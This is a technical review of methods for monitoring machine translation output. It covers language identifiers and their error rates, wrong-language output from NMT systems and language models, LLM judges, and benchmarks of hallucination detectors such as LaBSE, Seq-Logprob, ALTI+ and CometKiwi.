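A multilingual NMT model is a single network that translates between many languages. It usually identifies the target language from a marker at the start of the source text. In *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020) trained such models on 55 million sentence pairs in 100 languages, always with English on one side. They then tested the models on zero-shot translation, which is translation between languages that the training data never paired, such as French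 and German.

The models' output was often in the wrong language despite the marker. One French sentence came back unchanged, and another that should have been translated into German became "Les Member States have been consultedés", a mixture of French and English. According to langdetect, an automatic language identifier, only 36% of one model's zero-shot outputs were in the requested language, compared with 85% when translating in two steps through English. Some of the remaining 15% may be langdetect errors, because the data included film subtitles and software text, which are often short and therefore harder to identify.

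Most of the problem came from a lack of training on the zero-shot language pairs. Zhang and colleagues had the model translate a training sentence, such as a German one, into a randomly chosen language, then trained it to translate the result back into the original German. After this extra training, 86% of zero-shot outputs were in the right language, and the average BLEU score rose from 4.0 to 10.1.

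Researchers usually report the opposite share, the off-target rate:

Off-target rate = outputs identified as being in a wrong language / all outputs

*On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that an average of 29% of translations were in the wrong language across 90 zero-shot directions, with a maximum of 95% for Turkish to Gujarati. Of these off-target translations, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the source. Scarce data explains only part of the problem, since the off-target rate was higher between two well-resourced languages (27%) than between a well-resourced and a poorly resourced one (21% to 23%).

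Chen and colleagues traced the failures to a weak signal about the target language. When they translated the same French sentences into ten languages, the encoder's vectors for most of the targets overlapped with those for English. The decoder therefore had little information about which language to produce, and it had been trained to produce English far more often than any other language. Tokens shared between languages made the problem worse. Giving each language its own decoder vocabulary cut the off-target rate to 5%, but increased the model from 308 million to 515 million parameters. Splitting only the most widely shared tokens cut the rate to 8% without a larger vocabulary.

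### How an identifier works

Most current identifiers use fastText, a simple and fast method of classifying text. It breaks a text into words and character n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive characters. The Serbian word for milk, "mleko", contains the three-character sequences "mle", "lek" and "eko". The Croatian "mlijeko" contains "mli", "lij", "ije", "jek" and "eko". Each word and sequence has a learned vector, and the classifier adds these up and calculates a probability for every language it knows:

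h = Σ e(g), summed over all words and n-grams g in the text

P(language a) = exp(wₐ · h) / Σ_b exp(w_b · h)

Here e(g) is the vector for g, and wₐ is the vector of learned weights for language a. If three languages have scores (w · h) of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest probability is the confidence score. The identifier would return the first language at a threshold of 0.5 but no answer at 0.7.

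GlotLID and OpenLID both use this method. GlotLID covers far more languages, but OpenLID uses only training data with open licences. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared eight identifiers on six datasets, including a new collection of 373,230 lines of web text labelled by volunteers who knew the languages.

| Identifier | Languages | F1, 76 shared languages | False-positive rate, same languages | F1 on the new web text | Lines per second |
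|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 1,868 | 91.6 | 0.1% | 68.6 | 3,127 |
| CLD2 | 158 | 84.7 | 0.2% | 79.3 | 43,735 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 193 | 78.5 | 0.5% | 68.0 | 13,123 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 218 | 77.7 | 0.5% | 72.6 | 10,867 |
| CLD3 | 99 | 61.6 | 1.4% | 66.2 | 2,026 |

The shared languages allow a fairer ranking than the web-text column, where each score covers only the languages that the identifier supports (96 for GlotLID and 68 for CLD2). GlotLID's web-text score of 68.6 is far below the 96.5 it scored on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences. Most language model output is tidier than web text, so a monitor's accuracy on ordinary sentences is probably closer to the FLORES+ score.

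The newer OpenLID-v3 adds a label for text that isn't in any language, such as code. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 97.7 for it on FLORES+, compared with 98.4 for GlotLID. On FastSpell, a set of web text in closely related languages, OpenLID-v3 scored 91.1 and GlotLID 91.4. Accepting a label only when both identifiers agreed raised precision on that set to 97.1% but reduced recall to 87.8%.

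### Where identifiers go wrong

A monitor flags an output when the language identifier doesn't label it as the requested language. Its false alarm rate therefore depends on the identifier's recall for that language. If recall is 54%, the monitor wrongly flags 46% of the outputs that are in the right language. The monitor misses a failure when the identifier labels text in another language as the requested one.

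Closely related languages cause both kinds of error. In a test on parliamentary debates, OpenLID-v3 had a recall of 54% for Serbian in Latin script, and GlotLID had 32%. A human reader would tell Serbian from its neighbours by spellings such as "mleko" and "mlijeko", but Fedorova and colleagues found that shared vocabulary often outweighed these clues. Other sentences had no such clues. In the Norwegian part of FastSpell, a native speaker judged that 40% of the samples labelled Nynorsk, one of the two written standards, were also valid in the other, Bokmål. A monitor could accept either label in such cases, though it would then miss real confusion between the two.

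Names, numbers and short strings are difficult for a similar reason. GlotLID labelled a list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Indonesia, and the title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans. Fedorova and colleagues found errors on the name "Georg Johannes Toft", which a correct translation into German or Danish would leave unchanged. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of fewer than ten characters from their data because identifying their language was often meaningless. This is a problem for a monitor because texts under 50 characters had the highest failure rate in Wu and colleagues' study of 16 million translations.

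Most language detectors return one label for the whole input, so they handle mixed text poorly. A detector might label a correct German translation as English if a long English explanation follows it, and would probably pass a German text with one untranslated English sentence. Checking each sentence separately helps in both cases, but detectors are less reliable on shorter inputs.

Languages with little training data are harder still to identify. In a small test in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), an older fastText model recognised only 3 of 40 Somali texts. GlotLID recognised 29 and labelled the others as languages such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. Identifiers also have to assign a label to text in languages they weren't trained on. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes "out-of-model cousin" errors, in which such text gets the label of a related language. Identifiers also wrongly give some labels to text of all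 kinds. Fedorova and colleagues call these "trash bin" languages, and one example from a large web collection is Ligurian, a regional language of Italy.

A language identifier can do well on benchmarks and still be wrong about most of the text it labels as a rare language. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Caswell and colleagues in which an identifier had a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data. When the researchers used it to collect web text in many languages and checked the results by hand, the median precision was 5%. Benchmarks contain similar amounts of each language, but the web doesn't. If 100 lines in a million are in a rare language, an identifier with a false-positive rate of 0.2% will wrongly label about 2,000 other lines as that language. Even if it also finds all 100 real ones, fewer than 5% of the lines with that label will be correct.

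A monitor has an advantage over a web crawler because it knows which language to expect. It can compare the probability of the requested language with those of a few likely alternatives and ignore the other 1,800 or so languages. English and the source language would have covered 92% of the off-target outputs that Chen and colleagues found. Those two alternatives are less sufficient for language models, which often write in a neighbouring language instead, according to Wu and colleagues. Identifiers are weakest in those cases. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports that UniLID, a newer identifier, averaged 0.723 on closely related languages and national varieties, compared with 0.532 for fastText.

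### Language confusion in language models

When a language model replies in the wrong language, researchers call it language confusion. The Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024, tests for it on general requests. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes its two settings. In one, the prompt and the expected reply are in the same language. In the other, an English prompt asks for a reply in another language. The main score is the line-level pass rate:

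Line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the requested language / all responses

A reply with nine lines in Hindi and one in English fails, so the measure catches switches that a single label for the whole reply could miss. But a correct reply also fails if the identifier mislabels one line. If the identifier recognises 99% of correct lines and its errors are independent, a correct ten-line reply passes only about 90% of the time.

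A detector based on low token probabilities could miss many switches to the wrong language, because the wrong-language token can be the model's first choice. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points in Qwen3-8B's output where a token from another language was among the candidates for the next token. The wrong-language token was the model's first choice 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. The paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages as the model writes.

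Changes to a model can also cause sudden language confusion. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), researchers used English data to make a Qwen2 model forget certain information. The model then answered most questions in Chinese, whatever language they were in. Metrics that compare wording with a reference gave these answers a score of zero, which could easily be mistaken for successful forgetting. A language check would have shown that the scores came from the switch to Chinese.

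For translation, the wording of the prompt has a large effect. In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 66,000 sentences from 22 language pairs, using fastText with a confidence threshold of 60% to find wrong-language output. They used three prompts. The first only labelled the source and left a label for the translation, the second asked for a translation, and the third also told the model to output only the target text.

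| Model | Labels only | Request to translate | "Only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.18% | 0.64% | 0.68% |
| Tower-Plus-72B | 2.05% | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 11.65% | not tested | 0.37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.67% | 15.87% | 4.03% |
| T5Gemma-XL | 25.41% | 19.35% | 14.23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.82% | 31.82% | 0.46% |

Many of the flagged outputs probably contain a good translation. With the first two prompts, Gemma added explanations to more than 97% of its outputs, and its wrong-language rate was 31.82%, which equals 7 out of 22. This suggests that the identifier flagged nearly every output for seven of the language pairs, perhaps because the explanations were longer than the translations. With the strictest prompt, the best models have rates of only about 0.5%, so the identifier's own errors could account for a good part of the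 remaining flags. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

A language check also requires knowing which language the output should be in. *OLA* (2026) studies conversations in which users mix languages and don't say which one they want, so the model has to infer it from context. This is rarely a problem in translation because the user normally names the target language.

### Why an LLM judge is not a substitute

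A language model can identify languages, though less well than a dedicated tool. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 91.8 on a sample of the 76 shared languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. The gap was much wider on African languages, where GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6.

LLM judges don't always penalize translations in the wrong language or variety, even when instructed to. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) with human annotators on translations from the 2025 WMT contest. About 60% of the English–Egyptian Arabic outputs were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Both the annotators and the models were instructed to give zero to a translation in the wrong language or variety. The annotators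 did so consistently, but the models gave these outputs high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was above 0.90 between the human annotators but negative between the models and the humans, so the models did worse than random scoring. On separate data from 2023, none of the models matched any human annotation of "untranslated text" or "non-translation". People rarely agreed on those labels either, with F1 scores of 0.12 and 0.17.

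The Arabic result concerns output in the wrong variety of Arabic, which is harder to notice than output in English. Almaghout and colleagues also turned off or limited reasoning in the three open-weight models, and a newer judge might do better. Still, the result is a good reason to run a dedicated detector alongside the judge, since a translation's accuracy doesn't affect a language identifier's output. But the detector has to distinguish the varieties that matter. OpenLID-v3 would not have caught this failure, because its developers merged eight varieties of Arabic under one label after the previous version often confused them. Even the volunteers who labelled the CommonLID data often disagreed about which variety of Arabic a line was in.

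### What a language check can establish

A fluent answer in the requested language, such as "La capital de Francia es París", passes every language check. Qian and Scherrer found a similar case in real output, where a model asked for a translation introduced itself in English as "an AI assistant designed to be helpful". A language identifier would not flag this reply if the target language was English. Another language model estimated that such off-topic replies made up roughly 12% of the unwanted content they found, and wrong-language text 7%.

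If a language identifier reliably shows that output is not in the requested language, the translation has failed, but output in the right language can still fail in other ways. The check is still useful because it is fast. On a laptop processor, GlotLID can check a million lines in about five minutes and CLD2 in under half a minute, so an operator can check every output and use slower methods only on those that pass. Other tasks have requirements that are just as quick to test, such as whether a reply that should be JSON can be parsed.

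## Which detectors best find real hallucinated translations?

A fluent hallucination in the requested language passes every language check, so an operator needs other detectors. LaBSE is the best single detector in the main German–English test, but not in tests on other languages. Detectors differ in the kinds of hallucination they find, so combining several often helps.

### Results on the German–English dataset

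Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used ten criteria to choose the 3,415 translations in their dataset. For most of the criteria, they took the 250 most suspicious translations and another 250 from the most suspicious 0.4%. Professional translators still judged 60% of the selected translations correct.

Seq-Logprob found the most hallucinations of the criteria that need no reference translation, and it did about as well as COMET, which compares the output with a reference. COMET-QE, an older relative of CometKiwi, was among the worst. It did well on oscillatory hallucinations but missed almost all the fully detached ones. Some earlier researchers had flagged a translation only if a quality metric also gave it a low score. Using COMET-QE for this check would discard nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob finds.

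COMET-QE probably failed because its training data contained few very bad translations. CometKiwi, whose training data did include hallucinations, had an AUC of 87.0% in tests by Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, compared with 70.2% for COMET-QE.

Simple rules found few hallucinations. A rule that counts repeated phrases flagged 32 translations. All 32 were oscillatory hallucinations, but the rule missed 54 others. A rule that looks for identical outputs from different source sentences flagged 47 translations, of which only 10 were hallucinations.

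Dale and colleagues then tested ALTI+, which estimates how much the source contributed to the output. It did about as well as Seq-Logprob on hallucinations overall, but on fully detached ones its precision was 67.4%, compared with 31.0% for Seq-Logprob, when both caught 90% of them. ALTI+ averages the source's contribution over the whole output, so a translation that is only partly detached can still have a normal score.

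LaBSE's precision on fully detached hallucinations was slightly higher, at 70.3%, and it far outperformed both internal detectors on all hallucinations combined. Dale and colleagues also tested XNLI, a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another. They applied it from source to output and from output to source, then multiplied the two probabilities. Its overall AUC was 90.9%, close to LaBSE's 91.7%. XNLI also flags many translations that leave out part of the source, because an incomplete translation doesn't imply the full source.

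The next table shows the AUC that Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues measured for each kind of hallucination. Wass-Combo is their optimal-transport detector. The last column shows the false-positive rate when the detector catches 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached | False-positive rate, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 98.9% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 26.9% |
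| Wass-Combo | 96.6% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 47.6% |
| CometKiwi | 87.8% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 53.6% |
| Seq-Logprob | 95.6% | 71.1% | 80.2% | 59.0% |
| ALTI+ | 98.2% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 66.3% |

CometKiwi's false-positive rate of 53.6% is probably a mistake. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) reports 35.2% for the same model and data, which fits the other results better. When Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues tested each kind of hallucination separately, CometKiwi's false-positive rate was never above 43%. A threshold loose enough to catch 90% of each kind also catches 90% of all hallucinations, so the overall rate should not be much higher than 43%.

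The best detector depends on the type of hallucination. When set to catch 90% of fully detached hallucinations, LaBSE wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other translations, compared with 2.2% for ALTI+, 4.6% for Seq-Logprob and 33.7% for CometKiwi. CometKiwi is best for oscillatory hallucinations, with a false positive rate of 23.8% compared with LaBSE's 50.3%. Strongly detached hallucinations are hard for every detector to find, and even LaBSE has a false positive rate of 28.9%.

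Poor results on oscillatory output matter less for detecting abandonment, because many of the oscillatory hallucinations that Wass-Combo missed were mild. One example, "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design," is a clumsy attempt at the task rather than abandonment. Counting repeated phrases can catch the more severe loops.

The results for fully detached output are the most relevant to abandonment, but they are based on few examples. Only 44 of the 118 fully detached translations are distinct, so detecting one common output is counted as correct several times.

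The selection of the translations may also have favoured some detectors. Seq-Logprob and COMET-QE were among the ten selection criteria, so the dataset contains many acceptable translations that those two detectors score as suspicious. LaBSE and ALTI+ were not used for selection, so the acceptable translations are probably easier for them to classify correctly. The dataset also contains few hallucinations that looked normal on all ten criteria, so every detector could have lower recall in live traffic.

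### Results on other datasets

Other studies used different languages, translation models and ways of labelling hallucinations. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues also tested their detector on Romanian–English and Nepali–English translations. That data had no hallucination labels, so they counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators had rated it 1 out of 100.

Xu and colleagues tested their small classifier, which is based on source contributions, on German–English translations of European Union law and English–Chinese translations of TED talks. They collected the translations, and bilingual annotators labelled them directly.

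*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita et al., 2023) has the broadest dataset, with 144 to 197 translations in each of 18 directions. All of them come from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's NMT model for 200 languages. Sixteen of the directions are to or from English and cover eight other languages: five with plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The other two directions are between Spanish and Yoruba, which NLLB's training data never paired.

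The table shows the AUC for every dataset except HalOmi. For HalOmi, it shows the share of pairs of translations that a detector ranks correctly by severity, from no hallucination to a full one. With only two categories, this would equal the AUC, so guessing again scores 50%.

| | German–English, main dataset | Romanian–English | Nepali–English | German–English, law | English–Chinese, talks | HalOmi, average |
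|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 3,415 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 423 | 408 | 2,865 |
| Hallucinations | 294 | 237 | 30 | 189 | 111 | At least 3% in each direction |
| Source of labels | Translators | Quality ratings | Quality ratings | Bilingual annotators | Bilingual annotators | Translators |
| Model probability | 83.4% | 92.0% | 26.4% | 37.7% | 49.8% | 79% |
| Source contribution | 84.3% | – | – | 91.4% | 96.5% | 74% |
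| Optimal transport | 87.2% | 98.8% | 90.2% | – | – | 53% |
| LaBSE | 91.7% | 99.7% | 92.3% | – | – | 78% |
| LASER | 79.4% | – | – | 89.5% | 75.3% | 75% |
| XNLI | 90.9% | – | – | – | – | 67% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2% | – | – | 82.4% | 89.4% | 75% |

The source-contribution figures come from Xu and colleagues' trained classifier on their own two datasets and from ALTI+ on the others. Like LaBSE, LASER compares sentence embeddings, but its training didn't include ranking translations.

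Model probability (Seq-Logprob) has the most erratic results. Its AUC of 26.4% for Nepali is far worse than guessing, because hallucinations usually had higher probabilities than other translations. Repetition is the likely cause, since once a model is in a loop, the next repetition is easy to predict. Almost all the Nepali hallucinations were oscillatory, while almost all the Romanian ones were fully detached. Many of the hallucinations in Xu and colleagues' data were also repetitive, and a rule that counts repeated phrases caught 59% of the hallucinations in the legal texts and 71% in the talks. Seq-Logprob therefore needs a repetition check alongside it.

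Xu and colleagues' small classifier had the highest AUC on both of their datasets, one of talks and one of legal texts. A much larger classifier, which they trained on about 300,000 artificial examples, did almost as well on the talks, with an AUC of 93.3%, but on the legal texts its AUC was 45.6% and it caught only 21% of the hallucinations. They trained both classifiers on artificial failures, but the small one, which uses patterns of source contribution, generalized to legal text much better than the larger one, which uses the sentences themselves.

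### How HalOmi changed the ranking

LaBSE and XNLI did much better than Seq-Logprob on the main German–English dataset. In HalOmi, Seq-Logprob was slightly ahead of LaBSE on average and well ahead of XNLI. LaBSE did well there for languages with plenty of training data, but most external detectors did much worse for languages with less, and XNLI was close to chance. External detectors are separate models that were trained on little text in Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba. Internal detectors such as Seq-Logprob use only the translation model, so they don't depend on how well another model handles the language.

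BLASER-QE, whose encoder covers many more languages than most, is the exception among external detectors. It matched the best methods for well-resourced languages and outperformed all of them, including the internal ones, for other languages. When Dale and colleagues scored hallucinations and omissions together, BLASER-QE reached 79% for languages with little data, compared with 67% for Seq-Logprob, ALTI+ and LaBSE.

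Detection is especially important in languages with little data because models hallucinate more in them. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found average hallucination rates above 10% for every M2M-100 model when translating to or from these languages. Detached hallucinations were also more common there, and oscillatory ones less common.

The optimal-transport detector did barely better than chance at finding hallucinations in HalOmi, though it was considerably better at finding omissions, with a score of 70%. Reproduction errors are unlikely to explain the poor result, because Dale and colleagues' version came within two percentage points of the original results on the German–English data. Most of NLLB's attention heads put about 75% of their weight on the end-of-sentence marker, which may hide the differences between good and bad translations, but leaving out the marker and rescaling the remaining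 weights didn't help much. An operator should therefore test an attention-based detector on the exact model it will monitor.

Two of HalOmi's English–Spanish examples show how the other detectors differ. In one, NLLB correctly left the name "Kemet." unchanged, and in the other it turned a timestamp into a sentence about a social security bill.

| | Seq-Logprob | ALTI+ source contribution | LaBSE similarity |
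|---|---|---|---|
| "Kemet." (correct) | −2.76 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Timestamp (full hallucination) | −2.40 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Seq-Logprob is lower for the correct translation, probably because the output is a single rare word. The other two detectors separate the outputs easily. Very short inputs are common in live traffic, so Seq-Logprob could raise many false alarms there.

HalOmi also labels individual words, and for this task Dale and colleagues tested a variant of log-probability that measures how much the source changes the prediction:

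Contrastive log-probability = log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x) − log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The second term comes from running the model with an empty source. If a word is equally likely with or without the source, the difference is zero. This variant was better than ordinary log-probability at finding hallucinated words in well-resourced languages. Source contributions did better than either, and combining the measures worked best.

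HalOmi has its own selection problems. For well-resourced languages, many of the sources were Wikipedia comments, including slang and fragments. Translations from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba used only clean sentences, so the gap between languages partly reflects the different kinds of text. Dale and colleagues also prevented NLLB from repeating any sequence of four tokens, which excludes most severe loops. That probably helped Seq-Logprob, since loops are its main weakness. This time, LaBSE was also one of the methods used to select suspicious translations, which could partly explain its fall in the ranking.

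Seq-Logprob scored 79% and ALTI+ 74% on natural output, but when Dale and colleagues weakened NLLB's cross-attention to make it hallucinate, ALTI+ scored 83% and Seq-Logprob 72%. This is unsurprising, since ALTI+ measures the source's contribution and the intervention directly reduces the source's influence.

### Combining detectors

Because detectors miss different hallucinations, Himmi and colleagues combined them in a method called STARE. Scores such as a cosine and a log-probability are on different scales, so STARE first rescales each one:

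Rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum come from a reference collection of translations, which needs no labels. STARE then weights each detector's score by its rescaled value and sums the results. About 1,000 reference translations were enough to get most of the benefit.

| Detectors combined, German–English | AUC | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
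| LaBSE alone | 91.7% | 26.9% |
| Three internal detectors | 89.1% | 42.5% |
| CometKiwi and LaBSE | 93.3% | 20.7% |
| ALTI+, Wass-Combo, CometKiwi and LaBSE | 94.5% | 13.7% |
| All six detectors | 94.1% | 17.1% |

Adding CometKiwi to LaBSE gives much of the improvement, probably because CometKiwi detects the oscillatory output that LaBSE often misses. The four-detector combination halves LaBSE's false alarms, but Himmi and colleagues chose it based on its results on the same data, so it may do worse on other data.

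The benefit was smaller on the ten HalOmi directions between English and well-resourced languages. Combining seven detectors gave an AUC of 91.2%, compared with 88.8% for LaBSE. But at 90% recall, the combination had a false-positive rate of 28.9%, the same as Seq-Logprob alone.

That test may also have included provoked hallucinations. Himmi and colleagues describe more than 3,000 translations, nearly 35% of them hallucinations, but HalOmi has only 1,537 natural translations for those directions, and far fewer than 35% of these are hallucinations. If the test did include provoked hallucinations, its result is weaker evidence of how the detectors would perform on live traffic.

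Another way to combine detectors is to flag a translation only when two of them agree. On Xu and colleagues' German–English legal texts, their classifier and LASER together made no false alarms but caught only 46% of the hallucinations. In a more realistic test on 10,000 news sentences, where hallucinations were rare, the same pair flagged nine translations, eight of which were hallucinations. The classifier and the larger model together flagged 12, of which ten were hallucinations. Nobody checked the remaining translations, so the recall is unknown.

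### The Sinhala–English benchmark

The newest test of a combination of detectors is less encouraging. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) studied translation from Sinhala into English. They had no labelled hallucinations, so they made their own by altering correct English translations, for example by swapping names, changing numbers or replacing words with their opposites. They then trained a detector to find the altered words and combined its score with log-probability and LaBSE similarity.

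| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.972 |
| LaBSE | 0.882 |
| Log-probability | 0.880 |
| Best combination | 0.979 |

The best combination gave the trained detector a weight of 0.9, LaBSE 0.1 and log-probability 0. Its F1 score was 0.963, the same as the detector alone. The weights the researchers originally proposed (0.5, 0.2 and 0.3) reduced F1 to 0.927.

This is weak evidence against combining detectors. The trained detector was tested on the same kinds of alteration it was trained on, while the other two signals had no such training. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also summed the log-probabilities without dividing by length, so longer translations tended to look more suspicious. Seq-Logprob avoids that problem and might have received some weight in the combination.

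They also checked whether their detector uses the source. It flagged 4.5% of correct translations, but when they paired the same translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences, it flagged all of them. This is encouraging for detecting abandonment, where the output can be good English that doesn't match the source. However, a version trained without source text still had an AUC of 0.850, so many of the altered translations could be recognised from the English alone.

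The researchers then ran eight NMT systems on 1,485 Sinhala sentences. The number of translations the detector flagged ranged from 51 for the smaller NLLB model to 433 for OPUS-MT. Nobody labelled the output, so these counts do not show how often each system hallucinated. At a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the detector would flag about 67 translations even if every one were correct. The NLLB flags could therefore all be false alarms, but the much higher count for OPUS-MT probably reflects real errors.

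### Language models as detectors

Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, asked eight language models whether HalOmi translations contained hallucinations. They chose prompts and thresholds using the translation directions that involve German, then tested on the other 16. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), so the results can't be compared directly with AUC scores.

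For well-resourced languages, Llama3-70B had an average MCC of 0.63, compared with 0.46 for BLASER-QE. Ten of the 12 new methods beat BLASER-QE on these languages, including simple cosine similarity between embeddings. Part of Llama3-70B's lead may come from BLASER-QE's threshold rather than its ability to rank translations. A threshold set on German might suit BLASER-QE poorly in other languages, which would lower its MCC but not its AUC.

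For languages with little data, Claude Sonnet was the best language model and did about as well as BLASER-QE. BLASER-QE missed more hallucinations, while Claude Sonnet's errors were more evenly split between misses and false alarms. On translations from Yoruba into Spanish, BLASER-QE and six of the new methods performed close to chance. Claude Opus did best across both directions between Yoruba and Spanish, but its MCC was only 0.28.

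Results for single translation directions are fragile because some contain very few hallucinations. English–Russian has about seven in roughly 150 translations. A detector that catches five of the seven and raises two false alarms has an MCC of 0.70, and catching one more hallucination would raise it to 0.79. The language models may also have seen HalOmi during training, since it was already public. But all eight models are now old, and the strongest judges of late 2026 would probably do better.

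### Failures missing from the datasets

Like the main German–English dataset, the other datasets of real translations contain only output from conventional NMT models, so they include no refusals and no cases where a model answers a question in the source text instead of translating it. HalOmi also excludes any translation that annotators marked as garbled or in the wrong language.

Fully detached hallucinations are the closest match to complete abandonment, but they may be easier to detect because they share less with the source than an answer to it would. LaBSE's false-positive rate is 0.5% for fully detached output, but it would probably be higher for a language model that answers the text instead of translating it.

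## Do the detectors still work when the translator is a large language model?

The most direct evidence comes from commercial translation. Vasileva and Sim work at Language Weaver, part of the translation company RWS, which uses QE models to rate its output. They noticed that a QE model sometimes rated a translation "good" when the correct label was only "adequate". Human translators confirmed that some of these translations contained fluent additions the model had missed. Vasileva and Sim then built two detectors for such failures. Together, the detectors caught every refusal and comment in one set of language model translations, but they were much worse at catching small inventions.

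### Four kinds of overgeneration

Vasileva and Sim use "overgeneration" as a general term that includes refusals. Their four categories extend existing ones for NMT models, and the fourth is new.

| Category | What the output looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Words or symbols repeated to an extreme | The Italian for "wait", over and over |
| Detached | Often fluent, with all or almost all of its content missing from the source | An apology for not translating a text into Russian |
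| Partially detached | A translation with a chunk of extra text | "Translation into Italian:", followed by the translation |
| Minimally detached | A largely correct translation with a couple of invented words | A view of the sea becomes a "breathtaking" view of the sea |

Detached output is the category closest to task abandonment, but it is slightly broader. One model, asked to translate the fraction "1/3" into Japanese, explained that no translation was needed but then offered a Japanese version. Vasileva and Sim count this as detached, although the reply contains a usable translation. Prefaces such as "Here is the translation" are partially detached, and an operator may only need to trim them.

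Minimally detached output matters here even though it isn't abandonment, because a detector sensitive enough to find one or two invented words may also flag many good translations.

### Retraining a quality estimation model

One of the two detectors is a version of the company's own QE model. It uses XLM-R Large, a multilingual encoder, and had already been trained on about 850,000 rated translations in 29 language pairs, including output from both NMT models and language models. It scores each translation from 0 to 2, and thresholds turn the score into a quality category.

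Vasileva and Sim trained this model further on artificial overgenerations in 13 language pairs to make it give them low scores. They then reset the threshold to separate overgenerations from other output. Google's developers similarly added artificial failures to the training data for MetricX-25.

### Looking for words with no counterpart

The other detector, CheckAlign, flags an output if two or more consecutive words have no match in the source. It finds matches with AwesomeAlign, a word aligner that uses a multilingual encoder to link words in one text to their likely translations in the other. An earlier detector, *OTTAWA* (2024), also used word alignment, but it was tested on the NMT output in HalOmi.

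In an example from Vasileva and Sim, the English sentence "Al's was around the corner" became "il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo" ("Al's shop was around the corner"). The check below applies the rule to this example, using plausible links between the words.

| Output word | Source counterpart | Unmatched words in a row |
|---|---|---|
| il | none | 1 |
| negozio | none | 2 |
| di | Al's | 0 |
| Al | Al's | 0 |
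| era | was | 0 |
| dietro | around | 0 |
| l'angolo | the corner | 0 |

The count reaches two at "negozio" ("shop"), so CheckAlign flags the translation. The addition is useful, though, because an Italian reader might not realise that "Al's" is a shop. In the sentence about the sea view, only "mozzafiato" ("breathtaking") has no counterpart, so the count never exceeds one and CheckAlign misses the invented selling point. Vasileva and Sim chose not to flag single words because doing so raised too many false alarms.

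A refusal is much easier to detect, since hardly any of its words correspond to the source. An answer to a question in the source may be harder to detect. In "La capital de Francia es París", every word except "París" has an obvious counterpart in "What is the capital of France?", so CheckAlign would probably miss it. A longer, chattier answer is more likely to be caught because it is more likely to contain two unmatched words in a row. The four categories don't mention answers to questions in the source, so the results below provide little evidence about them.

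### What the two detectors caught

Vasileva and Sim tested both detectors on seven datasets, along with a combination that flags any output either detector flags. Each cell in the table below gives precision, then recall. Two datasets contain only overgenerations, so false alarms are impossible and their cells give only recall.

| Test set | Segments | Overgenerations | QE model | Aligner | Either |
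|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT translations | 4,901 | 54 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 1.00 |
| Examples from the company's development work | 955 | 239 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.75 |
| Examples reported during post-editing | 44 | 22 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Minimally detached output | 197 | 22 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.77 |
| Synthetic prefaces | 695 | 695 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
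| German–English NMT hallucinations | 380 | 380 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All data, including a customer prototype | 7,264 | 1,483 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.88 |

The WMT set is the most relevant to abandonment, because most of its overgenerations are refusals or explanations. The aligner found all 54, and the QE model found about 43. This is encouraging for detecting refusals, but the set is easier than live traffic. Vasileva and Sim looked for overgenerations only among translations with a human score of 10 or less out of 100, and the clean examples they added all scored 100. Live traffic would also include translations with scores in between.

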